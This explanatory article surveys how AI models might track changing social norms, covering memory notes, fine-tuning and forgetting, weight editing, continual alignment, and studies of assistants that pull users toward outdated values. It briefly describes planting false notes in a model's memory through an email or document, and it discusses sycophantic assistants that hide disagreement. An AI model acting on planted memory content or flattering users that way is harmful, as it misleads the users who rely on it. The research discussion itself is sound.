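A record of someone's beliefs is sensitive even if the assistant uses it well. OpenAI may use conversations and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. Removing a stored belief can take several steps, because deleting a conversation may not delete a note saved from it.

Someone other than the user could also try to plant a false note in the model's memory, for example through an email or document that the model reads. If the note doesn't record its source, neither the user nor the model can easily tell that it came from an outsider.

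### One person's opinion is weak evidence of a norm

These problems make a personal memory a poor way to keep a model up to date with a community's norms. If a user says that guests should take off their shoes, the model learns what one person wants, but not whether the neighbours agree or would disapprove of a guest who kept their shoes on.

Suppose a model assigns equal odds to 30% or 70% of a town's residents accepting some behaviour. If one randomly chosen resident accepts it, the probability that the true figure is 70% rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If five randomly chosen residents all accept it, the probability rises to about 0.99. But if one resident mentions it in five conversations, the probability should stay at 0.7, because the evidence still comes from only one person. A memory that stores five separate notes without their source makes it easy to count that resident five times. Results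 from PASB hint that repetition has some effect. With Hermes-Agent, spreading a claim over several turns raised the failure rate from 49.5% to as much as 53.3%, although agents saved the claim about as often.

Ignoring the user would cause a different error, because the user may be correctly describing a local norm that the model never learned. It is reasonable to count a switch to the user's view as sycophancy in MIST, whose moral dilemmas come from a collection that excluded controversial norms. In ordinary use, the same switch could be sycophantic or well informed, depending on whether other people in the community share the user's view.

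A personal memory can also preserve a view that the user has dropped. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, users changed a preference during earlier conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16.3% of the time when it had the full conversations, but 41.4% of the time with the memory system Mem0 and 48.6% with another, LightMem. A model can also answer incorrectly when it receives the new preference. With A-Mem, the smaller Qwen3-8B received both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but it answered only 24% of those correctly.

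In that test, users at least mentioned the change. OpenAI's dreaming process can update a note about a trip because the calendar shows when the trip ends, but a change of mind seldom has a known date. Someone who told an assistant in 2024 that fathers shouldn't take parental leave may think differently by 2026 and never mention it. The assistant might then keep defending the old view to them.

Notes would be safer if they recorded who said something, when, and whether the person was describing their own preference or other people's expectations. "In March 2024 the user said she wants guests to take off their shoes" gives a model much less reason to generalise than "Guests should take off their shoes".

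## How can new norms be written into a model without erasing old learning?

Storing new norms as notes in an external memory doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has learned. But the system may fail to retrieve the right note, and a developer who wants a new norm to affect all of the model's answers may have to change the weights. This is difficult because the same weights also produce answers that should stay as they are.

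### Why training on one norm changes others

Take an invented model with three weights, which rates from 0 to 1 how important it is for visitors to take off their shoes. One weight covers visits in general, one covers friends' homes and one covers temples. Each starts at 0.5, and the model adds the two that apply:

friend's home = visits + homes = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

temple = visits + temples = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

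Suppose people in a city stop expecting guests to take off their shoes at home, while the custom at temples stays the same. The developer trains the model to answer 0 for homes. Both weights behind this answer contribute equally to the error, so training lowers them equally until each reaches 0. The answer for temples is now 0 + 0.5, or 0.5. Although no training example mentioned temples, the model has lost half of its rule about them, which is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting.

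In a real model the connections are much harder to foresee. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names also began to show other behaviour typical of the 19th century. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found that training a model to express one value also changed how it expressed related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Every value they tried made the models more validating and sycophantic. Side effects can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), training a model to be spiteful changed its style of reasoning far more than training its style of reasoning changed its spitefulness.

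### Retraining, replay and adapters

Full retraining avoids teaching the new norm last, because the model learns old and new material together. But it is the most expensive option, and the older text still contains the old norm.

Replay is cheaper. The developer mixes examples of earlier behaviour into the new training data and reduces the sum of two errors:

loss = error on new examples + λ · error on old examples

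The number λ sets how much the old examples count. If the shoe model trains on the new answer for homes and the old answer for temples, its weights settle at about 0.17 for visits, −0.17 for homes and 0.83 for temples, which gives the correct answers of 0 for homes and 1 for temples. Chen and colleagues report that when developers continue pre-training on new text, mixing in 5% to 15% of older material consistently preserves general abilities. But developers have to keep the old examples, which may contain private data, or generate substitutes.

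Adapters, such as LoRA's added weights, keep the new learning separate, and removing one restores the original answers exactly. While in use, adapters protect the old answers only if the system loads the right one for each question. An adapter that stays on for every question can cause a lot of forgetting. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on an older model, T5-Large, training one adapter on a series of tasks lowered scores on the earlier tasks by an average of 40 points. Giving each task its own adapter, and pushing the adapters to change the model in different directions, reduced the drop to 9 points.

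A newer approach tries to find the few weights that matter for each new piece of information. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters a memory layer, a table of a million slots of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, training changed only the 500 slots used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. After the model learned 1,000 facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning.

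Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added such layers to a smaller existing model and trained it on medical exam questions. The model forgot much less than it did with LoRA or full finetuning, but it also learned less.

| Method | Medical exam questions answered correctly | General knowledge questions answered correctly |
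|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

Both studies tested factual knowledge. A norm such as respect for elders affects greetings, seating, gifts and forms of address, so it may be harder to store in a few slots than a fact.

### Editing a single judgement

Direct editing changes a stored association without a training run on many examples. Suppose a matrix W inside the model turns a vector k, which represents "cheating on an exam", into an output that leads to the word "dishonesty". The editor works out the output v that would lead to a different word, and changes the matrix like this:

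W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For other inputs, the output changes in proportion to the input's overlap with k, so inputs at right angles to k give the same output as before. The editing method ROME uses a more careful version of this update.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested whether such edits work for moral judgements. It used 1,200 edits, most of which replaced a common judgement with an unusual one, such as calling cheating on an exam "creativity". The table shows how often the model gave the new judgement.

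| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% |

ROME's edits usually failed when the prompt described the same action in other words, so they seem to have changed the model's response to a phrase more than its judgement of cheating. The edits hardly affected judgements of other actions, but Ripa and Davies consider their test of this limited. The 2024 experiments used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, so newer models may respond differently.

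A narrow test can make a bad edit look perfect. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) built small models that choose between a workshop promised to a few people and an unpromised one that would help more. The first edit made the model choose the larger group in every conflict, and its answers to factual questions remained correct. If the aim had been to break a promise only when at least three more people would benefit, the edited model would have failed, because it also broke every promise when the difference was one or two people.

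In a second model, one weight set how many extra people it took to outweigh an ordinary promise. Lowering this weight from about 12 to 2.5 made the model choose the larger group whenever the difference was three or more. At smaller differences, it still kept promises 91.7% of the time, the same rate as before. Ji designed the model to make this weight easy to find, and ordinary language models have no such labelled weight. But the test is useful for any model because it checks both the decisions that should change and those that should stay the same.

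### Learning during use

In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting its weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, had a model do this after every 1,000 tokens or so:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

The gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error in predicting the passage it has just read, and η sets the size of the step. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each has a fixed layer next to it to protect what the model learned in pre-training. With 3 billion parameters, the model used texts of up to 128,000 tokens as well as a standard design did, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length.

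The method is meant for long documents and starts from the original weights for each one. Making the changes permanent would be a problem for norms, because learning to predict a text doesn't involve judging it. An essay defending an abandoned custom would change the weights in the same way as an essay explaining its replacement.

Other researchers want lasting changes. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a model to choose which of its layers to update as new texts arrive. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights without training. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen.

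That study also describes the usual practice, in which developers train a model once, freeze it and deploy it. Companies keep their products current with new models, system prompts and memories outside the weights.

### The penalty that protects old norms

Continual alignment means repeatedly updating a model's trained behaviour as the standards it should meet change. Chen and colleagues summarise the aim as reducing this quantity:

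L = L_pref + λR − γM

- **L_pref** measures how badly the model fits current preferences.
- **R** measures how far its behaviour has moved from the behaviour that developers approved earlier, and λ sets how heavily this counts.
- **M** is an optional term for a memory of past preferences, which the method can consolidate or look up. The minus sign means that making better use of this memory lowers the total, and γ sets how much.

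The second term contains a conflict, which the shoe model makes visible. Leave out the memory term, measure every error by its square, and let R cover both old answers:

L = (home − 0)² + λ[(home − 1)² + (temple − 1)²]

The best answer for temples is still 1, but the best answer for homes is λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the answer for homes is 0.5, halfway between the old rule and the new one. Lowering λ to 0.25 reduces it to 0.2, and raising λ to 4 increases it to 0.8. Any penalty strong enough to protect the temple rule also preserves part of the outdated home rule. The developer could exempt homes from the penalty, but would first have to decide that the home norm had changed and the temple norm had not.

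Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a model loses good behaviour it once had, from alignment conflict, in which two norms that apply at the same time are incompatible. Most existing methods address only forgetting. A developer facing a conflict also has to decide how much recent preferences should count, whether safety rules should override local ones, and whether one model should follow different norms in different cultures.

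### LifeAlign: six tasks in a row

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on six sets of preferences, one after another. Their method has three parts.

LifeAlign changes the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is −log σ(r), where σ(r) is close to 1 if the model already strongly favours the better of two responses. It multiplies this loss by (1 − σ(r))², which is 0.81 when σ(r) is 0.1 but only 0.01 when σ(r) is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

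The second part is replay. After each task, the system adds a random 20% of the examples to a fixed-size store and mixes the store into the next task's training data.

The third part filters what the model has just learned. LifeAlign trains with LoRA, and after each task it keeps only the strongest patterns in the weight changes. It then splits these changes into a part that overlaps with the changes from earlier tasks and a part that doesn't. It halves the overlapping part and adds both parts to the model. For example, if earlier learning moved the weights along (1, 0) and the new task would move them by (0.6, 0.8), LifeAlign moves them by (0.3, 0.8).

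The table shows the scores another language model gave the answers. The first column is the average score over all six tasks at the end of training. The second is the average change in score on the first five tasks since the trained model learned each one.

| Method | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task after another | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Separate prompts for different tasks (L2P) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
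| Separate LoRA adapters (O-LoRA) | 48.7 | −18.3 |
| Replay alone | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| For comparison: all tasks at once | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign did about as well as training on everything together. The filter contributed most. Adding it to replay raised the final score from 49.1 to 55.6, while adding only the new loss raised it to 51.8. LifeAlign's advantage over replay alone depended on the model and was small with Mistral 7B, where the scores were 60.1 and 59.4. Separate adapters did poorly here after doing well in the T5 comparison, which also shows that a ranking from one set of tasks is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

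None of the six tasks involves a real change of norms. In order, they cover following instructions, answering questions as people do, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Harmlessness and helpfulness can conflict, but no task teaches that an answer from an earlier task is now wrong. A method can therefore score well just by preserving everything the model has learned.

The filter might even hinder a real change in norms. Suppose training on an old norm moved the weights by (1, 0) and training on its replacement would move them by (−1, 0). The whole second change overlaps with earlier learning, so LifeAlign would halve it and leave the weights at (0.5, 0). Replaying the old examples would also work against the change. Researchers could test this with a task that reverses part of an earlier one, but Chen and colleagues found no dedicated benchmark with conflicts between norms.

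### Does the order of training matter?

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied how long learned conduct lasts when later training rewards something else. In their mathematical model, an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule. It first learns in a setting where people always reward following the rule, and then moves to one that rewards only completing the task. If the agent counts all its experience equally and starts with no preference, the probability that it breaks the rule is

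(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

where h is the number of earlier experiences that favoured the rule and n is the number of later ones that favoured breaking it. The order makes no difference to this agent, because only the totals count. The authors compare it with an agent that forgets, moving 10% of the way towards each new experience.

| Agent | Experiences favouring the rule | Contrary experiences before it breaks the rule half the time | Contrary experiences before a first violation is likely |
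|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | Any number | At most 7 | At most 5 |

Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. One network learned to predict which action the setting would reward. With replay of its whole history, it broke firm rules 12% of the time after about 21 contrary experiences per situation. Without replay, it broke them more than 97% of the time after fewer than four.

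But replay also preserved bad habits. When the task-only training came first, the network with replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human rewards. Without replay, the rate of rule-breaking fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. Using replay to protect a model's honesty would therefore also slow its adoption of a new norm, such as one about parental leave. Brennan and colleagues note that an agent that gives more weight to recent experience can adapt to a changing environment, but it behaves well only while people keep rewarding good conduct.

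Nobody has yet shown that language models behave this way. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that would train an open model in both orders, with and without replay, on tasks that set a goal against a rule. Their design keeps people's judgements the same and changes only the training setting. To study changing norms, a version of the experiment could replace the task-only phase with judgements from people who have revised some of their norms and kept others. It could then measure the model's answers on the revised and kept norms separately.

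## Can an assistant that mirrors its users slow the change of their values?

Fine-tuning, memory and continual alignment are meant to help a model keep up with people whose values change on their own. But an assistant may also affect how those values change. If a man begins to reconsider his opposition to parental leave for fathers, an assistant that keeps defending his old view may delay his change of mind.

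*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. The paper highlights the danger of value lock-in, in which values stop adapting because something keeps pulling people back to earlier ones. Here the pull comes from what an assistant has learned about its user, whereas the "value-lock" that Bender and colleagues warned of came from old text in a training corpus.

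### Two equations and a lag

The equations represent a value as a position on a line, for example from 0 (fathers should never take leave) to 1 (fathers should take as much leave as mothers). They use three positions and three rates. The symbols λ and α have different meanings here than in earlier formulas.

- **E**, the environment, is the position that works best under current social conditions.
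- **V** is the position the user holds.
- **M** is the assistant's picture of the user's position.
- **w** is how quickly the user adapts to the environment through ordinary experience.
- **λ** is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user.
- **α** is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that picture.

In each step of time, the positions change like this:

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

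change in M = λ(V − M)

Suppose the environment is at 0.8, the man is at 0.5 and his assistant's estimate of him is still 0.4. If w is 0.05 and α is 0.1, experience moves him up by 0.015 and the assistant moves him down by 0.010, so he moves up by only 0.005.

Now let the environment move at a constant speed, v. After a while the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then becomes v = λ(V − M), so the assistant trails the user by v/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives v = w(E − V) − αv/λ, and rearranging it gives the user's lag:

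E − V = v · (α + λ) / (λw)

The number that multiplies v is also the number of steps the user is behind, so a lag factor of 40 means the user now holds the values that suited society 40 steps ago. The value of w is 0.05 throughout the table.

| Pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | User's lag, in steps | Assistant's lag, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
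| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 |

The second row uses the paper's default settings, under which the assistant doubles the user's lag. Those settings are illustrative, and a step has no fixed length in days or years. Readers can therefore use the formula to compare kinds of assistant, but not to predict how long a real change in norms would take.

The last row shows how much the lag depends on the assistant's updating speed. If λ were very large, the assistant would always agree with the user's current view, and the lag would return to 20 steps. In these equations, an assistant that mirrors its user perfectly therefore has no effect, and the extra lag comes from mirroring views the user has already moved away from. Some real memory systems have likewise kept following preferences their users had already changed.

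The assistant also delays change more than it slows it. Once the lag has settled, the user's values move exactly as fast as society does, with or without a pull. For the speed itself to fall, society has to depend on its members' values, which Tomašev and colleagues add in an extension. There, outside forces push the environment along at a given speed, while institutions drift towards the values people currently hold, at a rate κ. The whole society then moves at this fraction of the outside speed:

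1 / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, society moves at half the outside speed with no pull (α = 0), a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. People slow change in their institutions, and the institutions then give people less reason to change, a cycle the paper calls double stagnation.

### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

Norms can also change abruptly, such as after a new technology or an ecological crisis. To study this, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 60 values each, who influenced one another and changed slightly at random. In one experiment, they moved the environment by 0.8 units in a random direction and counted the steps until users regained 90% of their earlier utility, a score that falls as users and their assistants move away from the environment. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and the times rose sharply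 when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

In a more extreme test, the environment jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong one (α = 0.5) were still far behind at the end. The two basic equations imply a long delay for this second group, although the researchers describe it as trapped. With w at 0.05 and λ at 0.1, a user covers half the distance to the new environment in about 14 steps without a pull, 25 with the weak pull and 80 with the strong one. At the end of the test, 120 steps after the jump, the strongly pulled user would still have 37% of the distance to go. An appendix to the paper includes a proof that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away.

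People might be expected to give up an assistant that holds them back. But they may not notice, because the assistant agrees with them. In the simulations, the probability that someone uses the assistant depends only on the distance between its picture and their own values:

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²)

γ is how sensitive people are to disagreement, and its default is 5. Suppose society moves steadily by 0.002 units a step, with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1. The user ends up 0.24 units behind society but only 0.02 units from the assistant's picture, and so uses the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap: user and assistant agree with each other while both are out of date.

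Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides disagreement. The paper represents this by multiplying γ by 1 − s, where s ranges from 0, for an assistant that hides no disagreement, to almost 1. If the user and assistant are 0.5 units apart, the probability that the user uses the assistant rises from 29% when s is 0 to 78% when s is 0.8. Memory may make this worse, since several experiments found that stored notes make models more sycophantic.

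But in the equations, α does not depend on how much someone uses the assistant, so the assistant pulls just as strongly on a person who has stopped using it. The trust trap therefore affects how many tasks people hand to an out-of-date assistant, but not how quickly their values change. If the pull weakened as people used the assistant less, a large shock might free some of them from it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user falls behind society, the assistant should reduce its pull and update its picture of the user faster. If it only reduced its pull, the old picture would draw the user back once the pull returned to normal. But the assistant would have to know where society now stands, and current models' pictures of many countries are years behind the latest surveys. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would need some indirect signal, and that rapid adjustment could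 make it swing back and forth.

### What the equations take for granted

The paper proves that, in a steadily changing society, any pull from the assistant does harm and a stronger pull does more. This result follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions, rather than from anything discovered about assistants. In the paper's model, the assistant pulls its user towards the past, and the equations define harm as distance from the present environment, so in a changing society the pull can only increase the harm.

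The evidence for a backward pull is weak. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's minds, including one in which short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. These experiments are good evidence that AI can influence people, but the conspiracy experiment moved people away from their earlier beliefs, which is the opposite of a backward pull.

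The equations also define the right values as those that suit the environment. If a government began to persecute a minority, and people who went along with it fared better, the environment would move towards persecution. Someone who kept their older, more tolerant views would count as poorly adapted. The researchers concede this, and say that attachment to earlier preferences might protect people when a change is harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections.

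Even where society is moving in a good direction, an assistant that pulls users somewhat toward their past values may help them. The proof leaves out random fluctuations in what people value. When the researchers simulated large fluctuations, users with little pull from an assistant also did badly, because their values were too erratic. Someone who abandons long-held convictions after one persuasive video might benefit from a reminder of what they used to think.

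Finally, nobody in the simulated population dies or grows up, so the model leaves out the part of social change that happens when younger people replace older ones. An assistant that someone starts using at 18 has no record of their earlier values to pull them back to.

### Do conversations pull people back to their earlier views?

The best evidence on this comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

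The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the chatbot than without it. Their final choices differed by about 0.81 standard deviations with it and 1.03 without it. Agreement that reinforced people's views would have widened the gap, and 82% of the 249 experts who predicted the result expected it to widen. The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias, and the narrowing was not detectably weaker for moral or subjective decisions.

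Sycophancy still removed almost all the benefit of the conversation, but it did not push people further towards their starting point. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users more confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the gap returned almost to its size without a chatbot.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives more reason for concern. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds. The paper also shows mathematically that if an assistant picks examples to fit what a user already believes, even a rational user will become far too sure of that belief. People in the experiment who saw random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses. Other participants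 may never have seen a contradiction, just as a user might not if an assistant mentioned only the articles about parental leave that suited their old opinion.

Neither experiment measured lasting values or tested an assistant with a long memory of its user. A leaning that someone stated four minutes ago is also very different from a view they held two years ago. Still, Conlon and Schwardmann's results make it harder to assume that an assistant that mirrors its users will pull them back toward their earlier views.

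*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that measured values directly. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas in turn, including whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted the ratings for social values, such as concern for others and tradition, from those for personal values, such as success and independence.

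The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

| Chatbot | Shift towards personal values, compared with readers of the fixed text |
|---|---|
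| ChatGPT | 0.43 points |
| Claude | 0.38 points |
| Gemini | 0.31 points |

These effects were moderate, from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mostly from higher ratings for personal success, with little decline in concern for others. By the third dilemma the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Some of the shift may reflect extra time to think, since the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text.

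The shift disappeared by the next task, so it is far from lock-in. It could still affect a choice, because it happened while people were deciding what to advise. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the shift would build up, weaken or simply recur with daily conversations.

All three chatbots had no information about users' pasts, and all moved people in the same direction, towards priorities that the researchers associate with Western societies. They seem to draw users towards the same values more than they hold each user to their own earlier ones.

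Tomašev and colleagues cover that possibility in another extension, in which the assistant also follows fixed values set by its developer. Suppose two communities are best suited by values at +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the pull towards 0 is as strong as people's own adaptation, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike the lag, this distortion remains even when society stops changing. Rahman and colleagues did not find that their participants' priorities became more alike in direction, but they studied only a single conversation in a single country.

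### One chatbot and a whole population

If millions of people consult the same few models, and developers train new versions on what those people write, the models' output and people's writing could reinforce each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could leave a population with a few dominant ideas that are hard to dislodge. This kind of lock-in would eliminate disagreement, which the lag in the Google DeepMind equations need not do. If every user trailed society by 40 steps, people could still disagree with one another as much as before.

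Their mathematical argument concerns people who use one AI to help estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People then treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, report them with more confidence, and count them again in the next round.

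The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives the AI's report. If n · a · b is greater than 1, the group settles on a wrong answer and becomes ever more certain of it. For example, a group of 100 people finds the truth when both weights are 0.05, because the product is 0.25, but not when both are 0.2, because the product is 4.

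Lock-in among a million users would require weights only slightly above 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources work against the loop. The theorem also assumes there is a true answer that people can fail to reach. The question of how long a father's leave should be has no such answer, so the theorem applies to norms only by analogy.

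The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by GPT-4.1 Nano, which discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum. After each round, another copy of the model summarised the agents' opinions and presented itself as an authority, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, the agents' views converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and copies of one small model probably agree more easily than people do.

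For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, which 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied those about morality, politics and religion were. The results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo.
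- Each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.07.

The changes at the version switches are the strongest part of this evidence, because most other influences change gradually. Yet Qiu and colleagues say they can't rule out every other cause and don't know why the drops occurred. If a new version is better at certain tasks, people may start using it for those and raise fewer moral questions. Someone may also stop asking a chatbot about religion without changing their beliefs. The researchers also had to assume that WildChat's users resembled the people whose conversations were used to train the new versions.

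They suggest a more direct test that uses a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. The same tool could test for a backward pull by giving some users an assistant with an up-to-date picture of them and others one whose picture is a year old. The experiment would have to run long enough for some of the users' values to change.

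## Which changes in norms should a model follow, and who decides?

An assistant can keep up with its user's values only if it can tell when they have changed. Ignoring new answers would contribute to value lock-in. But people also contradict themselves because they are tired, distracted or undecided, so an assistant that treated every new answer as a change of mind would sometimes adapt to answers that don't reflect one.

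### Asking the same moral question ten times

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

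The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 38% of the time over ten showings. People wavered more on pairs where each patient had several advantages.

This measure ignores the order of the answers, so it cannot distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. Suppose one person answers A both times in the first two sessions and B both times in the third. Another answers A then B in each of the first two sessions and A both times in the third. Both gave their usual answer four times out of six, but only the first looks like someone who changed their mind.

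The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session to estimate how much each feature counted. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. The researchers split people into four groups at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over time |
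|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Different | 49 | The same, from a more complicated starting point |
| Unstable | Similar | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Different | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed their relative importance a lot |

AI models predicted the last group worst. Compared with the first group, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for a network trained on one person's answers, and 5 points higher for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's. Some of that gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random answers. The trend over time is better evidence of change, because steady inconsistency would cause many errors from the start but would not make them increase. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested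 it on later ones, its errors for the last group increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

Even so, Keswani and colleagues don't claim to know which changes were real. A person who comes to rely on fewer features may be tired or may have worked out what they care about, and their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

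The best way to combine a person's answers depends on whether they differ because of random error or a real change of mind. Averaging the last ten answers removes about two-thirds of the random error, but five answers after a change of mind, half of the average still reflects the old view. Giving recent answers more weight picks up the change sooner but removes less of the random error. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes combining a person's past, present and expected future values. This avoids picking one moment, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each set of values gets.

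The study lasted two weeks and used laypeople's answers to hypothetical questions. It shows how much noise a developer has to expect, but it can't show what a change in norms looks like over several years.

### Where could evidence of a changed norm come from?

Change is easier to detect in a population than in one person because individual slips largely cancel out. Suppose 60% of a town approves of some behaviour and everyone gives the wrong answer by accident one time in ten. A survey will show about 58% approval (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and so will one the next year unless opinion has changed. But with 1,000 respondents per survey, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points could be chance. If approval rose by one point a year, the surveys would have to be more than four years apart to show the rise clearly.

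Other signals are faster but easier to distort. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Years | Broad, but only for the questions asked | Hard for private groups, easier for a government that can block questions |
| User feedback | Hours or days | Only people who use the product and respond | Easy, through organised campaigns or fake accounts |
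| Observed sanctions | Days or weeks | Only behaviour that others can see | Fairly easy, since a small group can punish loudly |
| Public deliberation | Months | Few people, but with their reasons | Depends on who picks the participants and questions |

Observed sanctions come closest to the definition of a norm, but they are often hard to read. Wynn and colleagues note that online communities frequently enforce their norms by removing a post or not replying to it, so a model trained on what remains would miss much of the enforcement. Deliberation is the only one of the four signals that routinely records reasons, which Keswani and colleagues found missing from their own data. A developer could use the fast signals to spot a possible change in norms, then check it against the slow ones. For example, if complaints about an assistant's formality doubled in a month, a short survey could show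 whether most people in the country agreed with the complaints.

### Two cases and four answers

Detecting a change in norms is not enough to decide whether a model should follow it. In an invented country, the language has a formal and an informal word for "you". A bank's customers there increasingly prefer the informal word, but the bank's assistant still uses the formal one. In one town there, landlords have begun to turn away tenants from a religious minority, and neighbours shun landlords who accept them. A landlord asks an assistant to write a polite message refusing a family because of its religion.

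In both cases, the model should be able to describe the norm accurately, because a minority family that asks what to expect in the town needs a true answer. The disagreement is about how the model itself should act.

One answer is to follow the norms the community enforces. Wynn and colleagues tested only whether models can learn such norms, but their paper contains the main argument for following them. Norms vary too much between groups and change too fast for pre-training to keep up. Even arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greetings, help keep a community's wider system of rules stable. On this view, the bank's assistant should change its word for "you" when its customers do, because a newcomer has no standing to overrule the locals.

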